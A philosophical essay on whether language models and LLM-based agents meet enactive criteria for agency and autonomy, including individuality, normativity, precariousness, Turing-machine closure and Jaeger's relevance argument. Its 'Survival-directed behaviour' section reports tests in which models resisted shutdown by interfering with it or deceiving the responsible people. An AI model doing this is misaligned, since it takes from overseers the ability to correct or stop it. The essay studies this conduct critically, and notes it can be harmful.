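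A system that keeps learning can lose an old skill when it acquires new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and to avoid it the system may have to keep practising the skill. Whether the skill lasts then depends on the system's own behaviour, as it does for robot habits that newer ones can replace, but a saved copy of the system would restore the lost skill in full.

EcoBot-II comes closer than an ordinary battery-powered robot to having its existence at stake. Chris Melhuish and colleagues designed it to run on microbial fuel cells, in which living microbes turn unrefined organic matter into electricity. If the robot could gather enough of this matter by itself, its foraging would feed the microbes that power it, and neither could continue without the other. Melhuish and colleagues call this a symbiosis between microbes and a robot. Froese and Ziemke agree that it is a symbiosis,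 but deny that the robot has a metabolism, because its designers still imposed its need to maintain its energy.

They add that a robot which achieved this might give rise to something autonomous. The candidate would be the pattern formed by foraging and energy production, since those two processes sustain each other, and not the robot itself. The robot's frame would lie outside the pattern, because the pattern would use the frame but not maintain it. Froese and Ziemke suggest bringing the robot and the pattern closer together by letting the microbes' condition and the robot's controller affect each other, but they concede that nobody yet knows how to identify an autonomous system in a pattern of this kind.

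## Large language models and the agents built on them

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment and adding it to the text so far. To train one, engineers give it part of a passage, compare its prediction with what comes next, and adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights, to reduce the error. Further training favours the kinds of answer that people rate highly. *Transforming Agency* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025), by Lola Almendros and Barandiaran, first author of the 2009 definition, is the fullest application of the enactive conditions to language models so far.

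A model on its own does nothing until a prompt arrives, and answering leaves its weights unchanged. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and so leaves himself notes and photographs to keep track of what he is trying to do. Builders of LLM-based agents give the model similar help by connecting it to some combination of external memory, planning routines, self-checking routines, other models, and tools such as a web browser. An agent asked to organise a trip might list the steps, look up trains, save the prices in a file, and reread the file when it compares hotels.

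Many theories of mind would readily count what a language model does as agency. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that if thinking consists of drawing inferences from a representation of the world, then a model that reads a forecast of rain and recommends an umbrella is doing that kind of thing. The philosopher Luciano Floridi described language models as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros argue the reverse, that a model condenses the intelligence of the many people who wrote its training texts but has no agency, because it fails two of the three conditions for agency set out in 2009 and meets the third only in part.

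### The missing individual

The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings by sustaining itself. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the system would be in the case of a large language model.

The agent could be the weights, a file of numbers that can serve thousands of conversations at once without changing. It could be the running process, but this stops when an answer is complete and may restart on another machine when the next prompt arrives, with only the text connecting the two runs. It could also be the hardware, which is at least a single physical thing. But as Barandiaran and Almendros point out, it makes no difference to the chips which computation they carry out, or whether they carry out any. People and other machines keep all three in existence.

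For an LLM-based agent, a fourth candidate is the model together with its accumulated notes. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model is not the product of its own activity and is not even directly affected by it. An agent that keeps notes is directly affected by its activity, because what it did last week can change what it does today. But it is still not the product of that activity, since the notes stay on the disk whether or not the agent keeps writing them. Its owner can also run a newer model on the same notes or start two copies from them, and nothing in the agent's activity determines which copy is the original.

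### Borrowed purposes

Barandiaran and Almendros's first argument about normativity is that a language model's standard comes from outside the model, because engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces. The kitchen robot's reward for clearing cups is an external standard of the same kind.

They explain why the output nonetheless looks purposeful. People write for reasons that shape their texts, so a model trained on those texts produces output that is "purpose-structured". Later training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable, which makes it "purpose-bound". For example, a model that has done nothing to apologise for can write a good letter of apology, with an admission, an explanation and a promise in the right order, because so many people who were sorry have written one.

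Barandiaran and Almendros also argue from behaviour. A model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but they say that it never "realizes" a mistake unless prompted. This was a fair description of many early chatbots, but it fits less well with their own report that developers now build planning and self-checking into "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model can detect an arithmetic error and correct it without the user's help.

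The argument from training still applies despite this improvement. As with the kitchen robot, engineers could reverse the training so that the model "corrected" right sums, and it would be in no worse condition. The ability to notice errors therefore doesn't show that the model has a norm of its own.

Children also learn arithmetic from people who reward right answers, so the objection can't be only that the model's goals come from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that a person's particular goals belong to a network of interests and plans that sustains who that person is. Barandiaran struggles to get a sentence right because he wants to contribute to philosophy and regards himself as a philosopher. A failed sentence works against that identity, which he maintains by writing. The model has no comparable network that its errors could damage.

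### How far a model shapes its own course

Barandiaran and Almendros are less severe about interactional asymmetry. They describe the bare model as reactive, because a prompt starts it and it then follows a fixed, though probabilistic, path to its output. But each fragment of output becomes part of the input for the next, so they say a carefully set-up model can change the conditions that shape its later output. The additions that turn a model into an agent greatly extend this effect. An agent writes plans it later follows, chooses searches that determine what it reads, and saves notes that guide its future actions.

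Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict of "partially" seems strict by the 2009 definition. For this condition, the definition requires only that a system repeatedly change the conditions of its interaction, and even a thermostat seems to do that. An agent that decides which tools to open does it constantly. Barandiaran and Almendros stop short of a full yes partly because the model has no norms of its own to guide the changes, but normativity is already a separate condition, so this counts it twice.

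Their other reason is that a language model has no internal state. Whether this is true of an agent built on one depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If the text so far and the saved notes are part of the agent, it has a state that its own activity alters. If they are part of the environment, the agent is a fixed set of weights that reacts to the text it receives. No process in the agent determines where the boundary lies, so the doubt about whether it meets the individuality condition also applies to the asymmetry condition.

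### Interlocutor automata and midtended agency

If language models are not agents, they are automata. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish an *action*, which an agent defines from within, from an *operation*, which somebody else defines by its end result. They use *task* for anything that a person could carry out as an action and a machine as an operation, such as translating a letter. A machine that completes operations without human help is an automaton, however sophisticated it is. Language models are unusual automata because people can direct them in ordinary language, and they can direct themselves and one another in the same way.

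Barandiaran and Almendros call such a system an "interlocutor automaton", using "interlocutor" to mean both a partner in conversation and a go-between that connects people with an enormous body of digitised writing. They also call it a "library-that-talks".

A conversation with a language model can be a real experience for the person, even though nobody is at the other end. We often rehearse an argument with an absent friend and supply her replies ourselves. The model's replies do come from outside, but Barandiaran and Almendros think that the user still imagines the person behind them. They also argue against dismissing these systems as mere statistics, because people who do so tend to underestimate both the risks and the benefits, and because describing human beings at the level of neurons would make them look just as mindless.

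The term "midtended agency" describes what can happen when a person and a model produce something together. For example, a woman might write an essay with software that has read her earlier work and suggests how each sentence could continue. She accepts one suggestion because it is what she was about to say, and another because she decides, on seeing it, that it is what she means. Both suggestions feel like her own words, although the software produced them.

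A notebook can extend a writer's memory but can't do this, because it doesn't propose anything. The prefix "mid" places the process between an intention formed inside a person and one that she merely carries out with a passive tool. The word "assistant" misses this, since an assistant normally waits for the writer to decide what she wants. But the idea doesn't give the software its own agency. As in Tomczyk's combined systems, it is the human partner who maintains herself and has norms, and the suggestions become part of an action when she takes them up.

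### Language with something at stake

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, start from language and not from agency in general. They think that claims about what language models can do depend on two assumptions, that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. Enactive writers see language as an activity, which they call "languaging", in which people manage a shared situation that is always at some risk of going wrong. Birhane and McGann identify three features of this activity that they find missing in language models:

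- *Embodiment* gives speakers needs and experiences outside language. When words fail, two people can point at the broken tap, or appeal to what they both know about being cold.
- *Participation* means that speakers jointly keep the conversation on course. One study of ordinary conversation found that somebody asks for clarification about every 84 seconds.
- *Precariousness* means that the speakers can lose something. An ill-judged remark in a job interview may cost the candidate the job, while a language model that drafts the same remark risks nothing.

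"Algospeak" shows all three together. Automated filters on social media penalise posts containing certain words, so users write "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for "sex workers". People invent these terms because the subject matters to them, and the terms work because a community shares enough experience to guess what they mean. Birhane and McGann thought that a language model might swap words if somebody prompted it to, but would be unlikely to do so under pressure to keep a conversation going. They argued that if models felt such pressure, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards what the models "want" to talk about.

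That argument relies too heavily on behaviour. Developers could easily train a model to steer every conversation towards gardening, and the model would have no more at stake than before. Several of Birhane and McGann's other observations describe the chatbots of their time. In April 2023, Birhane found that ChatGPT lost track of a discussion and did no better when she returned to an earlier question after clarifying it. They also cite an analysis of 1,008 jokes by ChatGPT, over 90 per cent of which were versions of the same 25. Neither failing follows from the lack of a body, and a better model could avoid both.

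Their point about precariousness is different, because making a model more fluent does not give it more to lose. It is also narrower than Barandiaran and Almendros's point, since it concerns *linguistic* agency as people have it. A bacterium has plenty at stake but would also fail this test for linguistic agency, because it has no one to talk to.

### A threshold that does not require life

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil leave life and consciousness out of their definition of agency so that it doesn't exclude machines from the start. They define agents as systems that things can be "up to". It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it isn't up to the Mars rover whether to explore.

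On their account, three factors always influence what is up to an agent. The first is its *accessible history*, which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. The second is its *adaptive repertoire*, the range of things it can do and learn to do, and the third is its external environment. The agent's actions then change all three. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack nuts with a stone may begin trying to crack open everything it finds.

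Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that two experimental systems each had part of what was missing. Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built in 2023, connected GPT-4 to a web search, technical documentation, a programming console and laboratory equipment, and carried out chemical reactions on request. It could act on the physical world, but its set of tools was fixed and it started each experiment with no memory of the last.

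The other system had a memory but no physical world. Park and colleagues populated a simulated town with 25 characters, each controlled by a language model. A character started with a paragraph about its personality and relationships, and the program then added everything it did to a growing record. Before each action, the program retrieved the relevant parts of this record. From time to time it also had the model draw general conclusions from recent events and save those as well. When the researchers prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and characters who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents *within* the simulation. (Park and colleagues themselves claimed only that their behaviour was believable.)

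In the simulated town, a character that has often played music may save the conclusion "I like music", which leads it to play more music and so adds more musical episodes to its record. This pattern of behaviour helps to sustain itself, much like the habits of Egbert and Barandiaran's robot, and it seems the most promising place to look for individuality in a language-model agent. But it has the same weakness as the robot's habits, because the record would last without the music, and a character that took up painting would be in just as good a condition.

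Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reach a verdict similar to the enactive one, but they use a different threshold. They deny that a single-celled organism acts authentically, because its responses seem to depend on what kind of organism it is and not on what it has learned as an individual. A bacterium swimming towards sugar, the standard enactive example of an agent, therefore does not meet their threshold, although a suitably equipped language model could. They also accept either a programmer or evolution as a possible source of an agent's first goals. An enactivist would reply that the bacterium needs its sugar, whereas the characters in the town don't need their party or their music.

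### Limits overtaken and limits that remain

Barandiaran and Almendros reported that language-model agents were still far behind people on tests of extended tasks. They thought it too early to say whether such systems could operate even "as if" they were agents, partly because small errors add up when nobody catches them. They imagined an agent that follows a cake recipe with 98 per cent accuracy and leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge.

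Such a limit can recede quickly as each step becomes more reliable. If each step succeeds independently 98 per cent of the time, an agent will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 36 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that figure rises to about 95 per cent, and an agent that corrects some of its own mistakes will succeed more often still.

Tests of these systems also go out of date quickly. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves report that rapid progress forced the makers of ARC-AGI, a prize benchmark for general intelligence, to release a harder version in March 2025 and an even harder one, focused on agents, in July. Results on such tests do not show how well agents work in an office or a laboratory. But low scores may not last, so the case against the agency of these systems should not rest on them.

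Some agents now also retain information between sessions. Hermes Agent, a personal assistant from Nous Research, keeps notes and a profile of its user, which are included in the prompt in later sessions. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, say that it participates fully in language but has neither a body nor precariousness. It already meets van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold for having an accessible history. If an agent of this kind also writes itself new tools, and starts checking its work in ways that nobody asked for because this has helped before, it arguably meets their whole definition. They wrote that qualifying systems might exist by the time their article appeared.

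The effect of adding cameras, microphones or robot bodies is less certain. Birhane and McGann wrote that nothing in a language model's operation tracks its physical surroundings, but this is no longer true of models that control robots. Barandiaran and Almendros expected robot bodies to considerably change what such models can do. They thought images and sound alone did not give a model a body in the enactive sense, because a system that analyses a picture isn't exploring a world in which things go well or badly for it.

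The remaining enactive objections concern organisation. The agent's activity does not produce or maintain the agent itself, and its failures do not threaten its existence. More memory, longer tasks and fewer errors do not resolve either objection.

Another argument does not depend on capability or draw on enactivism. In *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Enzo Fenoglio holds that in a conversation with a language model, only the human can judge an output correct, answer for it, or give it practical standing by accepting it. In his view, making a commitment means occupying a position among others who can challenge and sanction you, and no test of behaviour can show that a system occupies one. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position. His argument is a good reason for holding people responsible for what their agents do. It has little bearing on minimal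 agency, which a bacterium can have without being able to make commitments.

Enactivists disagree about whether language models fall short of agency. Chen and Chen report that Tom Froese, who set out the two requirements for enactive AI with Ziemke in 2009, now argues that the most advanced models make sense of the world in a non-biological way, through a technologically mediated form of embodiment. His change of view shows that applying the tradition's concepts to machines takes interpretation. For those who accept the 2009 requirement of precariousness, there is still the question of what such a model stands to lose.

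### Survival-directed behaviour

Some laboratory tests seem to show language models protecting themselves. Researchers give a model a task and let it discover, from messages or files in the test, that somebody plans to shut it down or replace it. In some tests, models have tried to prevent this, for instance by interfering with the shutdown or deceiving the people responsible. If an animal did the equivalent, we would have little doubt that it was protecting itself.

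Precariousness, however, depends on how a system persists, not on whether it produces text about its survival or acts to protect it. Unlike the parts of a bacterium, a model's weights do not decay when the model stops running, and resisting a shutdown does not repair them.

A model's self-preserving behaviour follows what its input says about its situation, whether or not that text is true. If researchers tell a model that they will delete it at midnight, it may well act to save itself, even if they have no such plan. If they really will delete it but nothing in its input mentions this, it will carry on as usual. People also react to false alarms and overlook real dangers, so this does not by itself distinguish the model from us. But a person's condition can also affect what she does without anyone describing it to her, as when her blood sugar falls and she gets hungry.

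A model's resistance to being switched off has at least two ordinary explanations. Its training texts contain many people, animals and fictional robots trying to stay alive, so resistance is a likely continuation of a story about a threatened machine. Barandiaran and Almendros call such output purpose-structured. Training to complete tasks may also contribute, since a model can't finish a task once it is switched off. In that case it resists for the sake of the task, and the standard it serves is still the one its developers set. The behaviour can be harmful under either explanation, because a model can deceive an engineer whatever its organisation.

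Simulated worlds make the threat real within the simulation. Chen and Chen describe one by Mohamadi and Yavari (2025), in which four language-model agents each have a store of power that shrinks every turn. They can move, use resources, negotiate, threaten one another and transfer power. An agent whose store reaches zero shuts down permanently. In a similar world by Masumori and Ikegami, every action uses energy, and messages between the agents affect who gets more of it.

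In these worlds, an agent's output can determine whether it goes on acting, so the agent does more than produce text about survival. But only a character ends when the store reaches zero. The same weights can play another character a minute later, and the experimenters decided that zero would be fatal. A stronger case would be a program outside any such world that had to keep obtaining its own computing power to continue existing. Its survival-directed behaviour would then help keep it in existence, as the behaviour of Suzuki's blockchain agent would have to do if the agent paid its own running costs.

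### An artificial speaker that can die

Chen and Chen set out to engineer what Birhane and McGann found missing. They turned embodiment, participation and precariousness into criteria that an investigator can check in an artificial system. In their definition, a system has "synthetic linguistic agency" if it meets all three within one continuing life. They found six existing systems that qualify, including the two simulated worlds above. They then built a simpler system, the Embodied Mortal Agent, to see what changed when they removed each feature.

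The agent isn't a language model. It has a body consisting of one number, its health, which starts at 350 and can only fall. In each encounter a partner makes a request in either a polite or a businesslike style. The agent has four possible responses:

| Response | Cost in health at full strength |
|---|---|
| Refuse and say nothing | 0 |
| Refuse, but appeal for protection | 0.25 |
| Answer, and appeal for protection | 1.75 |
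| Answer, and propose protection in exchange | 1.75 |

Unless the agent stays silent, its partner then either protects it or doesn't. Without protection, the agent loses a further 4 points to ageing. All these losses grow as its health declines, and almost double near death. At full health, answering is therefore better than silence only if it brings protection more than about 44 per cent of the time (1.75 ÷ 4). An agent that always stayed silent would last about sixty encounters.

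The agent has to learn which responses bring protection. In some populations, partners tended to protect agents that answered a polite request with an appeal and a businesslike request with an offer of exchange. In others, partners had the opposite preferences. A statistical model uses past encounters to estimate how a partner will react, and the agent chooses the response with the longest predicted remaining life. Because the estimates are uncertain, the program draws a value from the plausible range for each, which makes the agent try different responses while it has little experience.

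After 60 encounters, the agents had learned the pattern of their own population and applied it to new requests from strangers. When they answered, they chose the fitting response about 20 percentage points more often than the other. This preference largely disappeared when Chen and Chen shuffled the records of which style had gone with which outcome. Agents that used what they had learned about styles and partners lived about 1.5 encounters (5 to 6 per cent) longer than agents that ignored these differences. When a partner departed from the usual pattern, learning about that individual extended an agent's life by more than 3 encounters.

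To isolate the effect of precariousness, Chen and Chen continued each agent's life under three conditions. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, the agent suffered damage in each round, but the program then restored its health. In the third, its health never changed and it earned points instead. The agents kept their learned preferences in all three conditions, and a well-chosen response still made protection more likely. The benefit carried over to the agent's health in the next round only in the first condition.

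That last result was inevitable, since a program that restores health after each round leaves no difference to carry over. The experiment is more useful for showing that three questions can have different answers: whether words affect a score, whether they affect the speaker's present condition, and whether they affect its future. Discussions of what is "at stake" for a machine often conflate these questions.

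### Whether engineered mortality is enough

The Embodied Mortal Agent answers one version of the objection that machines have nothing to lose. Its condition persists, its choices affect that condition, and it bases those choices on how much life it has left, so it can respond to a danger before it becomes fatal. This meets much of Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity.

The agent is much further from precariousness in the original sense. A cell's processes run down unless other processes in the cell renew them. Nothing in the agent renews anything. Its health is a number that counts down, and a partner can slow the decline. As with the simulated cell of 1974, the danger would disappear if the programmers set the rate of damage to zero. Chen and Chen concede most of this, describing self-production, operational closure and norms generated by the system's own organisation as a stronger target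 than their own.

Their method raises a further doubt about the agent's mortality. To compare the three versions fairly, they saved each adult agent and continued its life several times from the same point. An agent that dies in one continuation can therefore carry on from the saved copy in another, so it is mortal only by the rules of a particular run.

The measurable version of participation is also weaker than the original concept. The agent chooses among four acts, which a separate component puts into fixed wording, and its partners follow a script with two possible reactions. It never misunderstands anyone or asks what they meant, although repairing misunderstandings is central to Birhane and McGann's account. It is less surprising that existing systems meet Chen and Chen's criteria given how lenient they are. The criteria credit even a news recommender with participation in language,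 because it selects articles, users click or ignore them, and the clicks change its later selections.

Chen and Chen suggest attaching the process to a low-risk physical body that can suffer irreversible damage. This would remove the doubt about saved copies, at least for the body. The body would not repair itself, but people could repair it, and the 2009 definition allows an agent to depend on others. Suppose such a machine learned to persuade its owners to replace its worn parts, and without those repairs would soon be unable to persuade anyone. Its talking would then help maintain the body that lets it talk, so each process would enable the other. No current language-model agent meets this condition, though an enactivist could still object that the machine's owners would be doing most of the maintenance.

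## Whether a computer could be autonomous in the enactive sense

No current language-model agent maintains its own existence through its activity. Writers who start from such observations often conflate three claims, which are, from weakest to strongest, that no current system is an agent, that no digital computer could be one, and that nothing people make could be one. Examining current systems can support the first claim, but the other two need arguments about what computers and artefacts are in principle.

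Enactivists have often treated it as settled that digital computers are not autonomous. Thompson contrasts a cell or an ant colony, which determines its own behaviour, with an automatic bank machine, which people control from outside, and he classes traditional computers with the bank machine. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that this contrast fails by the enactivists' own criteria. They don't claim that minds are computers, and the account of computing they use doesn't require a computer's states to represent anything, so the usual enactive objection to representations doesn't apply.

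### A Turing machine as a closed circuit

Their example is a physical version of the machine that Turing described in 1936. A head moves along a tape divided into squares, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A table specifies what the head does, given the symbol it reads and the machine's current state. This invented machine has two states, R and L:

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
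|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | right | R |
| R | 0 | 1 | left | L |
| L | 1 | 1 | left | L |
| L | 0 | 1 | right | R |

On a tape full of 0s, the machine produces a growing row of 1s. It runs back and forth along the row, adds a 1 whenever it reaches an end, and turns round. Its earlier writing therefore affects where it turns next:

> the head reads a symbol → the table selects an action → the head writes and moves → the head reads the next symbol

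Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Following a 1998 paper by A. J. Wells, Villalobos and Dewhurst treat the machine's head and table as the counterpart of the person, and the tape as the counterpart of the paper, which is part of the person's environment. They compare the machine to a thermostat. If the sensor is in one house and the radiator in another, the sensor affects the radiator but the radiator doesn't affect the sensor. If both are in the same house, the radiator warms the air and the air affects the sensor, which closes the circuit. An ordinary Turing machine is also closed, because it reads the same tape it writes on. It would be open if it read one tape and wrote on another.

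Thompson describes the nervous system in nearly the same terms, saying that what an animal senses depends on how it moves, and vice versa. Villalobos and Dewhurst conclude that if this circle makes the nervous system operationally closed, the Turing machine is operationally closed too.

Their other criterion is structural determinism, Maturana's principle that a system's structure determines how it responds to outside events. A 0 makes the machine above write a 1 and reverse direction, whereas a machine with a different table might leave the 0 alone and move on. The same is true of a universal Turing machine, which reads its program from the tape, because the same program would have a different effect on a machine built differently.

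The machine clearly meets this criterion, but so does every other physical system. Maturana held that all of them are structurally determined, and gave the example of starting a tape recorder by pressing a button. Villalobos and Dewhurst mention a marble table, whose structure determines that a light touch changes nothing. They are right that enactivists can't use this criterion to exclude computers, but meeting it is no evidence of autonomy, since a marble table meets it too.

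### What stops when a part fails

An enactivist can reply that closure among changes of state is different from closure among processes that produce or sustain one another. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) want the concept of autonomy to give practical criteria for telling cognitive systems from others. Villalobos and Dewhurst report that Di Paolo and Thompson distinguish conditions that enable a process from conditions that only alter it. For example, resetting a thermostat's target alters how it regulates the temperature, whereas unplugging it stops the regulation. Operational closure requires enabling relations.

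We can test the machine above by breaking one part at a time. If it can no longer write, the head still runs back and forth along the row, but the row stops growing. If the motor fails, the head goes on reading and writing on a single square. If the sensor jams and always reports a 0, the head keeps writing and moves between two squares. Reading, writing and moving affect one another, but none of them keeps the others going. They all depend on a power supply and working hardware, and the loop contributes to neither. In a cell, by contrast, the reactions and the membrane keep each other going.

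*Conscious enactive computation* (2018) also objects that a closed feedback loop isn't enough for the autonomy that Froese and Ziemke require. It tries to improve the argument by considering the closed paths that finite automata, machines with a finite number of states, take through their possible states. Any such machine that is deterministic and receives no new input eventually follows a closed path, because it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. A traffic light repeats its states in this way, but this does nothing to keep the light in existence.

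The enactive reply is sound, but it weakens Thompson's case for the nervous system, since a loop of sensing and moving is no longer enough. Enactivists have to add that if an animal's movements stopped fitting what it senses, it would soon fail to feed itself, and its brain would die with the rest of its body. They have not always been this strict. *The Embodied Mind* illustrated autonomy with Bittorio, a ring of simulated cells that follow a fixed rule. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) describes how Bittorio switches between two stable patterns depending on the sequences it encounters, and concludes that it is a purely "syntactic processor". Villalobos and Dewhurst report that enactivists added precariousness partly because such abstract models can satisfy closure.

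Another difficulty is that closing the circuit through the tape does not give the machine the individuality that the 2009 definition requires, whether the tape is part of the system or its environment. If the tape is part of the system, everything relevant to the computation is inside the system, and the machine has no environment to interact with. If the tape is the environment, the machine has something to interact with, but the closed loop runs through its surroundings and doesn't distinguish the machine from them.

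Casper and Artese (2020), in *Maintaining coherence in the situated cognition debate*, object that Villalobos and Dewhurst's argument fits Maturana's theory better than later enactivism. Contemporary enactivists require adaptivity as well as closure, and neither a thermostat nor a Turing machine is adaptive. The objection is fair for an ordinary Turing machine, but Villalobos and Dewhurst also propose a machine with more at stake.

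### A machine that finds its own fuel

Engineers usually keep a computer's power supply independent of its results. A calculator that gets a sum wrong doesn't run out of electricity because of it. Villalobos and Dewhurst point out that this is a choice made for the user's convenience, and imagine a mobile Turing machine whose computations solve the problem of finding its own chemical fuel:

> computing guides the search for fuel → the search supplies fuel → the fuel powers the computing

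This loop passes the test that the earlier one failed. If the computing stops, so does the search. The fuel then runs out, and nothing restarts the computing. Each process enables the next, so this is closure in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense. The machine also needs a factory to build it and ground to drive on, but *The Enactive Approach* explains that a closed network may still depend on processes outside it.

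Villalobos and Dewhurst claim only that such a machine would have some degree of precariousness, "or something close to that". They quote a condition from Di Paolo and Thompson that a process isn't precarious if outside support alone would keep it going without the network. So if the owner refuelled the machine whenever it ran low, its computing would continue without the search and would no longer be precarious. A machine left alone in a field would therefore be a better candidate for autonomy than one that laboratory staff kept fuelled.

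The head, tape and wheels would survive an empty tank, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart. How much this difference matters depends on what kind of fragility autonomy requires. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrate each with a glider from the Game of Life. The 2009 definition requires that the *processes* in the network run down without one another, and the machine's processes do. The loop of computing and foraging therefore seems to count as autonomous if the definition is taken literally. But, like the foraging pattern that Froese and Ziemke described, the loop uses the hardware without maintaining it.

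The example therefore refutes the view that computing and enactive autonomy are incompatible by definition. It does not show that the machine would be an agent, and Villalobos and Dewhurst say they have not dealt with individuation, norms or purpose. Dewhurst, in *enactivism computation and autonomy*, also allows that enactivists may have other reasons for rejecting computation. Computing plays a fairly modest role in the example, because the loop would be just as closed if a clockwork mechanism could find fuel equally well.

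### Jaeger's argument from relevance

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) denies that any purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even one with a robot body. An algorithm is a sequence of precisely defined operations, and Jaeger thinks no such sequence could work out for itself what matters. He proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry" because he thinks programs imitate what organisms do without having the organisation that makes organisms agents.

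His argument uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. A chess program operates in a small world, where somebody has specified the pieces, the legal moves and what counts as winning. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and sometimes misleading, and nobody has divided its surroundings into problems for it to solve.

Suppose a robot has to make a living room safe for a toddler. It could search through a list of hazards such as sockets and sharp corners, but the list might leave out the pills in a visitor's handbag. To draw up a better list, the robot would have to decide which features of the room are relevant to the child's safety. That decision is another search, which needs its own list of candidates, and so on without end. Jaeger concludes that no algorithm can solve the general problem of relevance, and that organisms,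 even bacteria, deal with it all the time.

Jaeger cites *How organisms come to know the world*, a 2022 paper he wrote with Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman, for the view that the obstacles to general intelligence in machines are philosophical rather than technical, since they concern what algorithms are. He and four colleagues returned to the subject in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), whose subtitle calls agency and cognition "fundamentally not computational". *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) makes a similar contrast in the language of physics, holding that autopoietic systems, unlike Turing machines, change their structure as they develop and so have no fixed space of possible states.

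The argument in Jaeger's 2023 paper needs five premises, and he supports some much better than others:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Organisms face a world that nobody has divided into defined problems | Argued: they are tiny compared with their surroundings and perceive them only from their own position |
| Not every problem in such a world can be put in formal terms | Partly argued, from the regress; Jaeger says "probably" |
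| An algorithm works only with variables, rules and goals that somebody has supplied | Largely true by his definition of an algorithm's world |
| A robot running an algorithm has the same limits | Argued, from the separation of software and hardware |
| Organisms handle relevance in a way that no algorithm could | Mostly assumed |

The argument depends most on its last premise, and Jaeger's own example makes that premise look doubtful. He says that a bacterium can distinguish food from toxins because it has evolved mechanisms for doing so, but such a mechanism can be simple. Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacterium stays near its food using one reaction and one rule for tumbling, and a program calculates every step. Jaeger could answer that nothing is really food *for the program*. That seems right, but it concerns what the program has at stake and doesn't show that computation can't tell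 food from toxins.

The regress also arises for organisms if they have to determine relevance by searching. A bacterium avoids it because it inherits sensitivities to certain chemicals. A program can avoid it in a similar way, by starting with sensitivities that its designers supplied. The regress shows that searching alone can't determine relevance, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't do whatever else is needed.

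Jaeger's argument is also not a mathematical proof of non-computability. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. He could prove this because the problem can be stated exactly. Jaeger can't give such a proof, since his point is that problems of relevance often can't be stated exactly. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands add that existing proofs of undecidability in physics apply to idealised models that involve some kind of infinity, so nobody has yet proved that anything in nature is undecidable. They take seriously the idea that life and cognition go beyond what algorithms can describe, but at present this is only a possibility.

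### Bodies, simulated cells and learning programs

Jaeger says that an algorithm spends no energy to persist and that people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how it performs. An obvious objection is that a physical computer is more than its algorithm. An algorithm on its own doesn't act, and neither does a DNA sequence written on paper. But a physical computer heats up, wears out and needs power, and Villalobos and Dewhurst's machine would stop for good if it failed to find fuel.

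Jaeger replies that a computer's program does not make the hardware that runs it. In a cell, DNA specifies the enzymes that help to read and copy it. Whether these enzymes work depends on how they fold, which depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. It is as if a Turing machine's tape produced the head that reads it. A robot's sensors and motors, by contrast, come from a factory, as do the rules that connect them to the program. This is a strong reply, but it restates the enactive requirement of self-production for hardware and has little to do with relevance or computability.

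Simulated cells pose a different problem for Jaeger, who accepts that programs can imitate autopoiesis and mentions systems in which operations rewrite the program's own rules. If a program could reproduce everything a cell does, no part of the cell's behaviour would be beyond algorithms. Jaeger answers that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. He relies on mathematical arguments by Robert Rosen and others, which he does not set out in the paper. Existing simulations reproduce only parts of what cells do, so they don't refute him.

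Even a perfect simulation of metabolism would leave the question of autonomy open, because it would sustain nothing outside the simulation. Simulated regulation, however, can control real things, as when a computer that simulates a helmsman is connected to a rudder and steers a real ship. A self-maintaining body might therefore use a digital computer to regulate its behaviour, even though the computer could not replace the chemistry that maintains the body.

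Learning programs challenge the premise that an algorithm is confined to its small world. Some agents write and save new tools, which later let them do things that nobody listed in advance. Jaeger would say that these tools are still programs in a language somebody supplied, and that whatever a learning program finds was already in its data. But evolution has produced new kinds of protein even though every protein is a chain of amino acids from a small standard set. What a new protein does depends on its surroundings as well as its sequence, and what a program does also depends on its surroundings once it controls a laboratory or trades in a market.

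This is a good objection to the idea that a fixed code rules out new abilities, but it doesn't show that a learning program has purposes of its own. The program may use every new tool to pursue a goal that its developers set. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) distinguishes systems confined to rules that somebody else has fixed from systems that *materially* rebuild the constraints that make new functions possible. An agent that writes a new program changes what its computer does, but it doesn't change the processor or its power supply.

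### From present systems to all artefacts

Jaeger makes a good case that neither the programs nor the hardware now used in AI are organised autopoietically, and that adding parameters or data does not change this. His conclusion agrees with the enactive verdict on language models and doesn't depend on his argument about relevance.

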